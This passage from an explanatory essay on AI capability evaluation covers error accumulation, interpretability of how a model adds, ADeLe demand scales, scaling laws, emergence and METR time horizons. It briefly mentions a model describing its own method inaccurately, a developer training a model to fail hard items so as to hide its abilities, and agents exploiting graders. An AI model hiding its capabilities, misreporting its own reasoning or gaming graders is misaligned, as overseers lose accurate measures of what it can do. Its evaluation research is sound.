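where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. (This version assumes two directions in which errors can push the output; the general formula leaves that number free.) If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant rate of independent slips that also gave 63% at 100 steps would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200, a much gentler decline.

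Raju and Netrapalli's Hanoi test was also better controlled than Apple's. Adding a disk increases the number of moves needed, so they kept ten disks throughout and varied how many moves they asked for. They shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still fell along their curve as the number of moves rose.

A good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines, and a different assumption about how errors build up fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, so they made it follow a single method, and the formula then worked. They also predicted that labelling each digit with its place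 would help a model attend to the right digits. On multiplication, with a prompt that did this, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Pro did without it. This result is more persuasive than the curve's fit, although the prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

These results come from particular models and setups. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built on language models completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) argues that stable execution of a long task requires dividing it up, but the one-move-at-a-time experiments suggest that this isn't enough. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the Apple results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

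### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes look at a model's internal process directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short prompts. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They used it to trace which features influenced the answer, then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

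When the model adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is about 92. The other finds the last digit from something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

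A behavioural test could show that the model adds correctly, but its own description would have been misleading about how it does so. Written working can also mislead. In a 2025 experiment by Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory, described in Quanta Magazine, replacing a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant text did not reduce its accuracy on a formal reasoning task.

The addition-table feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also unexpectedly active when the model was completing an academic citation. The model predicted the year 1995, which is the sum of the journal's volume number, 36, and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature helps produce the answer rather than just being active at the same time.

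The same method can distinguish between explanations that predict the same answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It might have memorised that answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The model therefore reached its answer partly by identifying the state, although the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

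Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. These papers may describe different processes, or similar processes in different terms.

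Research of this kind still depends on behavioural tests, because researchers have to establish what the model does before they can explain it. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check on their explanation.

### Could it all be a look-up table?

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's. The same objection applies to any capability test, because any finite set of results is compatible with many internal processes, and no behavioural test can prove which one produced it. For example, a table of 10,000 entries can hold every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A program that looked up its answers in the table would get full marks on any test of these sums, and so would a program that added.

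The usual way to check whether a model has only memorized answers is to test it with varied items it can't have seen. A table of sums for every pair of numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, and each of the 8 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 8B would have to account for more than 12 billion of them. A model that relied on a table with 90% of the sums would have about a 0.003% chance of getting 100 randomly chosen ones right. A complete table would pass the test, and the only argument against it is that it couldn't fit inside the model, which makes it very implausible but not logically impossible.

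The reply works less well against rival explanations that require less than a complete table. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a small table for last digits along with its estimate, and this method, like the school method, works on new pairs of two-digit numbers. Mistakes may reveal more than correct answers. If a model answered 85 for 36 + 59, it might have failed to carry or made a bad estimate. An answer of 105 would fit a bad estimate better, since failing to carry can't make the sum too large.

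Uneven accuracy across versions of a problem can also be evidence that a model isn't using a general method. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) changed simple problems in ways that preserved their structure and difficulty. Reasoning models did better than ordinary language models, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between versions. If they had reliably applied one general procedure, their accuracy should have been much steadier.

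The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells Quanta Magazine that people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust AI systems. Bubeck says in the same article that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to attribute it to a particular reason. The reasons matter most when a model faces something new. The two-digit table and the school method agree on every sum up to 99 + 99, but only the school method can add 100 and 1.

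## Can measured abilities predict performance on new tasks?

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average alone gives no reason to expect the model to do better on an easy AIME problem than on a very hard one. It is even less useful for predicting performance on another mathematics test, where the mix of easy and hard problems may be quite different.

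Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate systems mainly to predict how they will perform later, and uses mazes to show why this is difficult. A score of 80% on a set of test mazes does little to predict whether a system will solve a new one, because the test mazes may all have been small. The size of the largest maze the system reliably solves is more useful, because anyone can compare it with the size of the new maze. That size also stays the same if the tester adds more large mazes. However, most test items have no obvious size.

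### Rating what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace maze size with 18 scales that apply to almost any text question. The study began as a preprint and appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

Eleven of the scales rate cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five rate the knowledge an item requires, from natural science to everyday facts. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online) and volume (which reflects how long a competent person would need). Ten simple additions marked as a single item have more volume than one addition, but require no more skill with numbers. The researchers also record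 each item's "unguessability", the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and a rubric describes each level and gives three sample items. The researchers intended about a tenth as many people to be able to solve an item at each level as at the level below. A story that tests whether the reader can follow another person's false belief might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

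GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, giving 289,944 ratings, because rating them by hand would be very slow. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items for each scale, with three people rating each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the researchers before the meeting and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings, on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good.

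### From a success curve to an ability

To profile a model, the researchers run it on all the items and plot its success rate at each level of each scale. Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. To limit this, the researchers keep only the items at each level of a scale on which no other demand is rated higher. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is roughly the demand level at which the curve crosses 50% success.

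By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the study, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It should solve about half the items at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. This is similar to ability in item response theory, except that an item's difficulty comes from a rubric instead of other models' answers. Adding new models to the comparison therefore doesn't change a model's ability.

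Zhou and colleagues use the same curve to show how a score differs from an ability. Llama's average on the roughly 3,800 items behind the curve was 62%. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the average would drop below 40%, because most of the test would be very hard. The success rate at each level would stay the same, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change.

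With copies, this is true by construction. New items at level 5 might lower the curve if they also made heavy demands on reasoning, since the filter removes only items with a *higher* demand on another scale. The researchers acknowledge that their curves depend on which demands occur together in the collection. An ability estimate is much less sensitive to the mix of items than an average score is, but the mix can still affect it.

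### Comparing abilities with demands

The researchers' main example uses a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that requires those abilities at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

The study also includes a formula for such comparisons. For each scale, the researchers use the one-parameter formula from item response theory, with the demand in place of the item's difficulty. In the example, this gives:

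| | Ability | Demand | Chance on this scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 88% |

If the item needs all four abilities, the system's chance of success can't be higher than 12%. But the researchers' formula takes a kind of average across the scales, so strength on one can partly make up for weakness on another. An ordinary average of the four chances is 67%, and a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. The confident prediction of failure therefore depends on the assumption that the other abilities can't make up for the weakest one. That assumption is reasonable if the system lacks knowledge of a fact that the answer depends on, but less so if it could reach the answer another way, as a student who has forgotten a formula might derive it.

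### What the profiles showed

The ratings show which demands a benchmark makes and how widely those demands vary. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items also require considerable competence on most of the other scales. The same is true of the reasoning section of LiveBench. This may help explain why Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks rank models much as knowledge benchmarks do. Three other benchmarks, which test reasoning about time, cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish a good reasoner from a very good one.

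The researchers profiled 15 models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Knowledge increased mainly with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling people's minds. Some small models trained on a larger reasoning model's outputs had these advantages too. The result for modelling minds is the least certain because only about 300 items tested that ability.

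The comparison can't show that step-by-step reasoning alone produced these gains. The researchers told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, but limited them to 2,000 tokens of output, while the reasoning models could write 16,384. The study also left out the ordinary versions of Qwen, on which the small reasoning models were built. A cleaner test would compare each reasoning model with the model it was built from, at several output limits.

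The researchers also report diminishing returns to size. Nearly all the abilities rose only a little between the two largest models in both the Llama family and the small reasoning family. The researchers present ability as a better measure of this than accuracy, which can't go above 100%. Their ability scale also has a limit, though a softer one, because no item is rated above 5. They estimate abilities beyond that level by extending the curve past the data, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20 and giving that assumption half the weight in the fit. Some of the apparent levelling-off could come from this procedure.

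### Predicting individual answers

For the main test of prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each AI model instead of using the formula. The predictor takes an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. It is a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One uses averaged word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

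They judged the predictors in two ways. The first was AUROC, which Desai and colleagues call AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The second was calibration error, which measures how closely the forecast probabilities match actual success rates. The tester groups items with similar forecasts, finds the gap between each group's average forecast and its actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a predictor gives each of 100 items an 80% chance and the model solves 70, the gap for that group is 0.10.

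A good predictor needs both properties. Someone who forecasts 79.8% for every AIME problem would be perfectly calibrated on them but have an AUROC of 0.5.

The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with calibration error in brackets. More accurate models count for more in the averages.

| Items to be predicted | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
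| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama, though its probabilities were more accurate. Once the items had ratings, it took about 4 seconds to train on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. When the researchers held out whole tasks or benchmarks, the demand-based predictor had the higher AUROC, meaning it was better at separating successes from failures. The text-based predictors had probably learned features of particular tests, such as typical wording, that didn't help on other tests. People may also be poor at predicting AI performance. The researchers cite a study in which human forecasts of GPT-4's successes were only slightly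 better than chance.

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 is useful but far from reliable, since given one success and one failure, it ranks them the wrong way round a quarter of the time. It could help a company decide which of several models should handle a request, or which requests to send to a person, but it would not justify leaving a model unsupervised on a task where a single failure would do serious harm.

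"New" here means new to the predictor. The AI models may have seen the held-out benchmarks in training. The items also came from the same 20 benchmarks, which the researchers chose because they had clear answers that a program could check.

The figure for familiar tasks needs care for a different reason. It pools items from all 20 benchmarks, some much harder than others, so a predictor can do fairly well just by learning that Olympiad mathematics is harder than date arithmetic. Even someone who knew only a model's average on each task would get an AUROC above 0.5. The AIME question that introduced this problem is harder because it requires predicting which items *within* one test a model will solve, and a single AUROC for the whole collection doesn't measure that.

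Prediction was also weakest for o1, the stronger model, on new benchmarks, where users would most want it. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The researchers blame gaps in their collection, especially the shortage of very hard items. They expect wider coverage to make prediction as good on new benchmarks as on familiar tasks, but they haven't yet tested this.

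Marking errors may be another reason, since ratings of an item's demands can't predict them. When the researchers checked 100 grades by hand, 98 were correct. If 2% of o1's answers were graded wrongly, and all of those were correct answers marked as failures, they would make up about an eighth of its recorded failures.

Fewer scales would have predicted performance nearly as well, since AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74 with only six of the 19 inputs and 0.75 with all of them. The simple formula reached at best 0.76 on the full collection, against 0.84 for the random forest, although it needed no training beyond the ability estimates. Prediction alone is therefore a weak argument for having as many as 18 scales, and the case for them depends more on whether they help people understand a model's failures.

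A model can also forecast its own success. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studies this approach on 38 tasks in eight domains, using ratings of effort as well as confidence. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which an outside predictor was more accurate than the models' own confidence. But their own predictors have a practical drawback compared with self-forecasts, because each needs an AI model's results on thousands of items first. For the same reason, they can't forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

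### Factors that change with the sample

With factor analysis, which Kearns applied to puzzle scores, researchers infer the abilities from many models' scores instead of rating the items in advance.

Studies have found different numbers of these factors. Zhou and colleagues note that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and that Ilić and Gignac found only one a few months later. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The studies also disagree about what the factors represent. Kearns argues that they are often proxies for model size, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports that size made little difference to seven of its eight.

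Zhou and colleagues think the number of factors most likely changed from three to one because the sample of models was different. A human population changes slowly, so psychologists can treat its factors as fairly stable, but the population of AI models may look quite different within a year. The choice of benchmarks and the rule for deciding how many factors to keep could also matter.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined the effect of new models by adding them in order of release to a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. On four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the main component accounted for over 90% of the variance throughout. Its direction, which reflects how much each benchmark contributes, never turned by more than 0.6 degrees when a model was added. After Krakauer included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level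 science questions, adding DeepSeek V3 alone turned it by 6.4 degrees.

This partly supports Zhou and colleagues' complaint. New models can change the result, but in these data they did so only when they differed in a new way on at least one of the included benchmarks.

Krakauer also analysed each period separately. The main component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but warns that the samples are very small. With only four models and four tests, the main component would typically account for well over half the variance even if the scores were unrelated, so the 64% could easily be chance.

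A more basic disadvantage of factor analysis for prediction is that it cannot include a new benchmark until several models have been tested on it, whereas a rubric can be applied to an item before any model has been tested on it.

But the factor results also raise doubts about whether the 18 scales measure separate abilities in models. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the scales are distinct by correlating items' ratings on them, and found mostly low or moderate correlations. This shows that an item can demand one ability without another, but not that a model can have one without the other. If a single factor explains most of the differences between models, a model that is strong in one of the 18 abilities will usually be strong in the others. The finding that knowledge increases with model size while reasoning also depends on training is evidence for at least two separate abilities, but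 not for 18.

### How good are the scales?

GPT-4o rated the study's items, helped grade the answers and was one of the models tested. Its agreement with human raters is reassuring, but those raters had co-written the study and helped develop the method. Independent raters might interpret the rubrics differently.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Zhou, compared the levels with human success rates on items from school tests, reasoning tests and other sources. If the scales worked as intended, the share of people who succeed should fall by a factor of 10 with each level. The estimated factor was about 32 for volume and 17 for attention, but only about 5 for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning it was about 1, so items with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

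If these estimates are right, a model with an ability of 4 on two scales may be exceptional by human standards on one and ordinary on the other. This is a problem for comparing a model's abilities across scales, and for the formula that subtracts demands from abilities. The random forest is largely unaffected, because its decision trees use only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

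The estimates are uncertain. No test samples the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate how everyone would have done from the results of particular groups. They checked this method by having the models infer a full sample's known results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the inferred success rates correlated with the true ones at 0.92 or more. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the full sample's at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse on that test.

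Other researchers have reused the ratings for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller sets of test items that are cheaper to run. In their work on propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use them as inputs for predicting success. These uses show that the ratings are practical, but they don't test whether each scale measures what its name suggests.

The original results also cover a narrow range of AI systems. The most accurate model, o1 from December 2024, already solved 84% of the items. A more capable model would fail too few items for researchers to estimate its abilities well. The researchers propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to items now rated 5 or higher. They also left out tasks with long answers or several valid answers, and included few tasks that resemble an agent's work. An agent's success may depend on recovering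 from mistakes made many steps earlier, and none of the 18 scales directly measures this.

Publishing the rubrics also carries a risk. A developer who wanted to hide a model's abilities could train it to fail items above a chosen level, which would produce a believable profile of a weaker model.

### Is the prediction also an explanation?

Zhou and colleagues say their method can explain performance causally as well as predict it. In their example, the system fails because its second ability is too low, and it would be more likely to succeed if that ability were higher or the demand lower.

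One objection is that this explanation is circular. Researchers inferred the low ability from the system's failures on demanding items, so using it to explain another such failure may only restate that the system tends to fail on items of this kind. But the explanation also identifies what kind of item this is, and it implies that the system will fail on items from quite different subjects if they make the same demand. Results on new benchmarks moderately support this implication. Burden defends explanations that appeal to unobserved capabilities by comparing them to gravity, which is also known only through its effects. Burden considers such a construct legitimate if people share an understanding of it and the tests of it are valid, and counts successful prediction of future results as an important sign of validity.

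But accurate prediction doesn't establish a cause. The researchers' predictor still reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks when given only atypicality, volume and unguessability, even though these properties don't identify which cognitive ability a model lacks. Demands also tend to occur together. For example, ratings for forming concepts and abstractions correlate above 0.8 with ratings for some other demands. If a model fails on items that rate high on two demands, the cause could be either demand or something the rubrics don't cover.

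The study took its items from existing benchmarks, and the researchers did not vary one demand while holding the rest fixed. Experiments that did so would test the causal claim much more directly. Suppose the second ability in the example is knowledge of chemistry. A tester could add the necessary facts to the prompt, lowering that demand from 4 to 0 without changing the others. The formula's estimate for that scale would rise from 12% to 88%, and the first ability would become the new limit, at 73%. If missing knowledge had caused the failures, the system should then succeed more often. If it kept failing about as often as before, its low chemistry score would still help predict failures but would not be the reason for them.

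## Can past measurements forecast what future models will do?

To forecast a model that nobody has trained yet, forecasters have to measure a series of existing models, find a trend and extend it, because a predictor fitted to one model's results isn't enough. They may plot the trend against model size, training computation or date. Trends in capabilities aren't the ones they can extend most reliably.

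### Predicting loss

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Lower is better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that a simple formula fitted their losses:

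loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but losses follow smooth curves of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

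Loss is easy to predict partly because it averages over so many tokens that chance hardly affects it, and partly because training directly reduces it. But a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 only means that the typical probability of the right token rose from about 14% to 16%. The larger model might be slightly better at everything, or much better at the few tokens a proof depends on. Fine-tuning, tools and better prompts can also change what a model can do without affecting this loss.

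Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast how well it would do on HumanEval's programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but they left out the 15 hardest problems.

Loss and capability can also follow different trends. In late 2026, OpenAI's perplexity figures (e raised to the power of the loss) broke from their earlier trend, while two indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could be unusually good at predicting the next token but gain less than expected from reasoning at length.

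### The dispute over emergence

In 2022, forecasting a large model's capabilities from smaller models looked nearly impossible. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until the one with 13 billion parameters. The paper called these abilities "emergent", meaning that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not have predicted them.

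Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often produced the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets credit only if all ten are right, and mistakes are independent:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

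Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each with many steps, and gives credit only when every step is right. A model that gets half the steps right would most likely score zero, the same as a model that can't do any of them. Steady improvement on the steps would then look like a long period of no progress followed by a leap. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for near misses. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved much more smoothly with model size.

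Wei answered that only an exact answer counts in arithmetic, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. That is true for a user, but the jump could still be predictable. A forecaster who had seen reliability per step rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and expected 0.95 next, could have predicted 60% accuracy on the whole task.

Later work showed that better scoring doesn't always make capabilities easier to forecast. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because a model's choice depends on the probabilities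 of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option rises from 20% to 30% while one wrong option rises from 15% to 35%, the model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before.

These studies showed that an abrupt rise in a score is not, by itself, evidence of an abrupt change in the model, but they didn't show that every ability improves smoothly under some suitable measure. An ability can sometimes be predicted even when small models score at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task to make the ability appear earlier, then used the results to predict when it would appear without fine-tuning. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation, far less than the ten-thousandfold gap in the forecast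 of GPT-4's loss.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

All these methods need training details that companies now seldom publish. Outsiders can more easily plot performance against release dates, but ordinary benchmarks are bad for this because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which leaves little room for higher scores.

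*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that extends from easy to hard tasks by measuring each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. The horizon therefore describes task difficulty, not how long the model itself works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and people review runs that may have exploited the grader. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the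 agent's successes:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon/task length)))

This is close to item response theory, with the time humans take on a task in place of its difficulty. Because the model uses the logarithm of that time, each doubling of task length has the same effect on the odds of success.

For a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6, an 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon. The exponent is therefore 1.2, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a task ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 24 minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5 were similar, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

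A model that has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to use such a model therefore needs to know which of these groups its work resembles, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

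Many users would also want far more than 50% or 80% reliability. On the example's curve, the 99% horizon is only about 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score 99% at any length, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

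### Running out of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks in the test from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest, although the long tasks matter most for the newest models.

The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower values for old models and higher values for new ones make the trend steeper, and the doubling time among models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same quantity.

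The extra tasks narrowed the intervals only temporarily. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch up near the top. Here, Lee explains, the interval widens instead, because METR can't set an upper limit for a model that solves most of the hardest tasks. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate for this model from 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20.

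Choices in the analysis also matter more. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "now nearly saturated". From May, METR warned on its results page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tasks could no longer provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence such as the model's poor decisions about which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task.

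In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that this progress is also becoming more difficult to measure. The report adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

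The same update found that models performed much worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they are close to what a researcher does when choosing what to work on, and an automatic grader can't easily check either.

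### Is human time the right scale?

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

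Lee puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so most of that gain came in the range where gains were easier. The chart therefore probably exaggerates progress over that period, but the later rise from 40 minutes to many hours took more improvement than the chart shows.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost guarantees a straight line on the chart, because once METR assumes an S-shaped curve, a new model has to solve only one more long task to stay on the trend. This explains why small gains can look large, especially with so few long tasks. But the curve can't determine how many months pass before some model solves the next task, so the objection doesn't explain why the trend is regular over time.

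Another post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Sonnet was obviously better. The intervals are too wide to support claims about changes over a few months. But they include the uncertainty from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and both models did many of the same tasks. Comparing the models task by task could separate them much more sharply, as it does with ordinary test questions.

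METR most readily concedes the objection that its tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly allow automatic scoring. The people it times don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a 2-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, and says an experienced employee would often be faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that success fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with quite different time horizons. These replies support the rate of growth better than the number of hours, and forecasters need both to estimate when AI can do a particular job.

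The time-horizon scale may stop being meaningful for tasks that take weeks or months. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Most large software projects can also be partly split into parallel work. If an agent could reliably do two weeks of work, and other agents could divide a year's project into two-week pieces, its horizon might jump from weeks to years with little change in ability. Whether that would happen depends on how hard it is to divide the project, and dividing it may itself be a long task.

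### Which trend to extend

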